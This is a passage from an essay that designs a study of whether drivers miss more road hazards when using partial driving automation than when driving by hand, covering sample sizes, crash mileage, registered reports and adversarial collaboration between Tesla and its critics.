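Researchers can't ethically freeze the software, since an update may fix a dangerous fault. But if manual and automation days alternate, every version contributes data to both, and nobody will mistake the effect of an update for the effect of automation. The study should record the version in use at every hazard. It shouldn't try to rank versions, because with 2,000 hazards spread over 12 versions, each would have about 170, of which drivers might miss between three and seven.

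### Measuring what drivers did

The share of hazards missed should be the main outcome, named in advance so that nobody can later promote the most dramatic result instead. Response times, long glances and near-crashes would be secondary outcomes.

Response time should run from when the hazard becomes visible to the driver's first use of the brake or steering wheel. The moment the automation switches off is a less reliable end point. Wang and Zhou found that the driver had acted before the system switched off in 65.6 percent of takeovers that involved braking or steering. The delay between the two was usually tiny, but it depends on how each carmaker designs its system.

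A prompt takeover may also come too late to prevent a close call. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5 percent of them, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. A study that stops measuring at the takeover would miss the most dangerous moment in most of these cases. Researchers should identify near-crashes by the shortest time to collision, because this includes near-crashes in which neither the driver nor the car braked, which Tesla's count of emergency braking leaves out.

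#### Annotators and their agreement

The people who judge the driver's glances should not know whether automation was on. They would need video cropped to the face, since a steering wheel turning by itself would reveal that it was. Afterwards, they should guess which clips were recorded with automation on. If they guess right much more often than expected by chance, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should tell readers.

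Two annotators should code each hazard independently. Mueller's team had a senior annotator review 30 percent of its clips, which is useful, but a reviewer who can see someone else's labels may be inclined to accept them.

Simple agreement rates are misleading when misses are rare. Suppose two annotators each label 2 percent of hazards as missed, entirely at random. They will still agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

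*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators would agree on 96.1 percent of hazards by chance, agreeing on 98 percent would score only (0.98 − 0.961)/(1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

#### Missing video

Missing video could ruin the study. Mueller's team lacked glance data for about a third of first-stage reminders, and losing video for even 5 percent of hazards would be a serious problem in a replication. If drivers missed 2 percent of the hazards with usable video, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 1.9 percent, if they caught every hazard without video, to 6.9 percent, if they missed them all. That range is wider than the difference the study is meant to detect.

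Infrared cameras would help in the dark and with some sunglasses. The plan should also commit the researchers to keeping every listed hazard in the total, reporting how much video is missing on manual and automation days, and publishing the results under both extreme assumptions.

### How many hazards and how many drivers

Suppose drivers miss 2 percent of hazards by hand and 4 percent with automation. Using the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent hazards needed in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is

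*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, this gives about 1,140. The answer is very sensitive to the miss rates, which nobody knows yet:

| Missed by hand | Missed with automation | Independent hazards per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

The second row also shows why a study needs more hazards if drivers can switch the system off. If they miss 4 percent of hazards with it on and 2 percent with it off, and have it on for half the hazards, they will miss 3 percent on automation days. The study would then need more than three times as many hazards as if the system stayed on. To limit this increase, researchers should count only hazards on roads where the system is designed to work and drivers use it most.

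A driver's responses to different hazards are not independent. With ten hazards per driver and a within-driver correlation of 0.1, the clustering correction multiplies the number of hazards needed per condition by 1.9, to about 2,160. If different people drove in each condition, the study would need 216 drivers per group, or 432 in total.

Comparing drivers with themselves can take far fewer. Each person supplies hazards for both conditions, which halves the number at once. Some drivers are also careless however they drive, and when researchers subtract a driver's manual miss rate from the same driver's automated one, much of that carelessness cancels out. How much depends on *r*, the correlation between drivers' underlying tendencies to miss hazards in the two conditions. With *m* hazards per driver in each condition and a within-driver correlation of *ρ*, the multiplier becomes

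1 − *ρ* + *mρ*(1 − *r*)

| Correlation between conditions (*r*) | Multiplier | Drivers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 216 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 159 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 102 |

A study planned around the middle of this range would need about 160 drivers to finish, and would have to recruit more to allow for dropouts. With 160 drivers, the track test would also have 80 per group.

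Suppose each commuter drives 1,000 motorway miles a month, half of them on manual days, and meets a hazard every 100 miles. Each driver would then meet ten hazards in each condition every two months. The main comparison could use the last two months of the six, when habits have had time to form. Over the whole study, the 160 drivers would cover 960,000 miles. That is large but realistic, since the MIT programme had reported a little over half that distance by 2017 with 122 drivers.

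The replication would be much weaker at showing how supervision changes over time. Comparing the first two months with the last two among 80 new users could reliably detect an increase of about 4 percentage points in the gap between automated and manual miss rates, but not a much smaller one. The sample would still be far larger than any of the three Volvo groups, which is useful because those groups showed such different patterns.

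### Why crashes would take far more driving

Crashes are the outcome people care about most, but counting them would take hundreds of times as much driving. To detect a 20 percent fall in the crash rate with 80 percent power, a study needs about 630 crashes, roughly 350 in manual driving and 280 with automation. At one crash per 500,000 manual miles, that requires about 175 million miles in each condition, or 350 million in all.

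That crash rate comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It gives American drivers' rate as 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 526,000 miles. Using the unrounded rate raises the total to about 370 million miles. The rate covers all roads, but crashes are rarer on motorways, so a study of motorway driving would need even more miles.

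Kalra and Paddock asked how far fully driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safer than people. For a crash rate 20 percent below the human one, they arrived at 65 million miles. The three differences between their calculation and this one account for the gap:

- They treated the human crash rate as known exactly. Estimating it from manual driving adds uncertainty, which multiplies the miles needed in each condition by 2.25.
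- A study that compares two conditions has to drive those miles twice.
- They tested only whether driverless cars were safer. A study that also allows for automation being more dangerous needs 1.27 times as many miles.

Together these give 65 million × 2.25 × 2 × 1.27, or about 370 million miles. Kalra and Paddock said that their estimate was optimistic and that treating the human rate as uncertain would require more driving. For deaths, their method gives 11 billion miles.

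Drivers' freedom to switch the automation off also increases the mileage the study needs. If they used automation for half their miles on automation days, a 20 percent reduction would show up as only 10 percent, and detecting it would take about 1.5 billion miles.

Some engineers think Kalra and Paddock asked the wrong question. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one of them argued that nobody develops a car without good reasons to think it safe, so we should ask how much test driving adds to that confidence. This question is more realistic, but he accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove. The result would also depend on how confident each side was beforehand, and the two sides here have very different levels of confidence.

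Only a carmaker has enough cars for a crash study. Tesla's cars drove 1.9 billion miles on Full Self-Driving in North America in ten months. A carmaker could randomly choose which cars receive a new kind of attention reminder first, then let outside researchers count the crashes. The study would cost little, because the company has to distribute the software anyway.

### Rules that both sides could accept

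#### Publishing whatever the result

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. It is weak protection if nobody checks the registration against the published article. *The Uptake of Preregistration* examined 134 preregistered sports-science articles that stated a hypothesis. In 80 of them, the original registration contained no hypothesis, and in 13 it contained a different one.

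A registered report is stricter than ordinary preregistration. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

Registered reports seem to work. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, which describes a large set of replications that used this format, cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. In the registered reports, 56 percent of the main results were negative, compared with 4 percent in the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap, but a 4 percent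 failure rate is hard to believe in any field.

The funding contract has to stop sponsors from delaying or blocking publication, because a journal's promise doesn't bind them. Carmakers and insurers could fund the study and have 30 days to correct factual errors about their systems. A university with no stake in the result should hold the recordings. Approved researchers, including Tesla's and IIHS's, could analyse the video on the university's computers but not take copies. Anyone should be able to download an anonymised list of every hazard, with the condition, the software version and whether the driver looked in time.

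#### Designing it with opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. According to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), what was apparently the first explicit one began after two teams got markedly different results from separate experiments. The situation here is fairly similar.

The best model is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then collected data from 256 people. They refined the analysis on a third of the sample and ran the actual test on the rest, and key predictions of both theories failed.

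The supporters did not simply concede. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that one side published its own reading of the data. But because both sides had helped write the predictions, neither could easily dismiss the test as unfair.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than usual but rated the results more highly. About a third said that views had shifted, and nobody said the results favoured the opponent. Everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was close to it, so the survey probably makes the method look easier than it is. The participants advised appointing a neutral arbiter and putting the terms in writing.

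For driving, the team should include an author of the 2019 paper, someone from IIHS, a Tesla engineer and an outside critic. If the best-known people refuse, Isch et al. suggest recruiting colleagues who share their views but have less at stake. The arbiter and the data collectors should come from outside the MIT programme, which has produced evidence on both sides.

Opponents can also share a mistake. The psychologists Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers worked together to settle a dispute about income and happiness. Rohrer and Wenz (2024) objected in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions* that the three had interpreted a pattern across people as the effect of money, which requires additional assumptions. Tesla and its critics could similarly agree to compare automated with manual miles and overlook that drivers chose when to use the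 automation. One safeguard is a "red team" that looks for errors before they cause serious problems, as described in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

### Cost, safety and privacy

At 50 miles an hour, 960,000 miles comes to 19,200 hours of video, too much for people to watch in full. Software could pick out likely hazards, and annotators could watch a random 2 percent of the video, about 380 hours, to estimate how many the software had missed. If each of the 9,600 expected hazards took an annotator ten minutes, coding them all twice would take 3,200 hours, or nearly two years' work for one person. Equipping the cars and maintaining the cameras for six months would probably cost more than the coding.

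The road study adds little danger, since people would drive their own routes using a product they could legally use anyway. But with 160 drivers, the cameras may well record someone asleep. The researchers would then have to step in, which changes the behaviour they are studying. They should specify in advance which behaviour triggers a call to the driver and who decides whether to make it. The analysis should count hazards up to that call as usual and report later ones separately.

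Participants should be able to delete trips, as they could in the MIT programme, but researchers should count deleted trips as missing data and report how many came from automation days. Passengers need to give consent as well. Drivers should know that a court might demand the footage after a crash.

### What existing recordings could supply now

Researchers could answer some of these questions without equipping a single new car:

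| Recordings | What they could supply | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| MIT programme | Whole trips with video of both the driver and the road, so annotators could list hazards first | Random assignment and recent software |
| Utah commuters | Randomly assigned manual days | Enough drivers, and a count of hazards |
| SHRP 2 | A miss rate for manual driving, and how much it varies between drivers | Partial automation |
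| Wang and Zhou's takeovers | Forward video for training software to recognise hazards | Video of the driver, and hazards that led to no takeover |

The MIT recordings are the obvious place to start. Annotators could list the hazards in a random sample of Autopilot miles and check whether the driver had looked at each one in time. This would test the broad claim on the same drivers, cars and software that the 2019 paper studied. It couldn't show whether the drivers would have done better driving manually on those roads, but a high miss rate would be enough to refute the claim.

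Wang and Zhou have also shown that researchers can find episodes in which the car closed on a vehicle ahead and nobody took over. One of their analyses used 1,887 closing episodes, of which 308 ended in a takeover within three seconds. They selected the comparison episodes deliberately, so these figures don't give a takeover rate, but researchers could use the same approach to build a list of hazards.

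### Which results should move each side

Both sides should write down their predictions before the study begins, even if the thresholds they choose are somewhat arbitrary. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, another adversarial collaboration, one side registered 20 percent as the level of student support for restrictions that it would consider a problem. That side admitted the number was partly arbitrary, but once registered, the number could not be changed to suit the results.

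The predictions can also be numerical. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* belongs to a project that registers what each theory predicts and then uses an agreed Bayesian method to compare how well the predictions fit. Here, suppose defenders predict that drivers miss no more hazards with automation, and critics predict that they miss 2 percentage points more. The study described above would measure the difference, *d*, with a standard error of about 0.71 points. The result would favour the critics' prediction over the defenders' by a factor of

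exp[(2*d* − 2)/0.71²]

| Extra hazards missed with automation | How strongly the result favours one prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 points | About 50 to 1 for the defenders |
| 0.5 points | About 7 to 1 for the defenders |
| 1 point | Neither |
| 1.5 points | About 7 to 1 for the critics |
| 2 points | About 50 to 1 for the critics |

Both predictions could be wrong, so these are not the odds that either side is right. A result of zero would still be consistent with an increase of up to about 1.4 points. The two sides would also have to agree before the study on how large an increase they would consider harmless.

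Other patterns would call for different changes of mind:

| Result | Who should change their mind, and how |
|---|---|
| Drivers look away more with automation but miss no more hazards | Critics should stop treating extra glances as proof of poor supervision |
| Drivers miss clearly more hazards with automation | Defenders should give up the claim that drivers stay vigilant |
| Drivers miss many hazards either way | Defenders should give up the same claim, and critics should stop blaming automation for the misses |
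| The extra misses come almost entirely on easy stretches of road | Defenders should accept that choosing when to relax has a cost, and critics that drivers do adjust to the road |
| Drivers look at hazards equally often, but hit the track obstacle more with automation | Anyone who relies on cameras to keep drivers safe should accept that watching the road is not enough |
| New users' extra misses grow over the six months | Defenders should stop relying on short studies |
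| Nearly all takeovers are timely | Nobody, because both sides already expect this |
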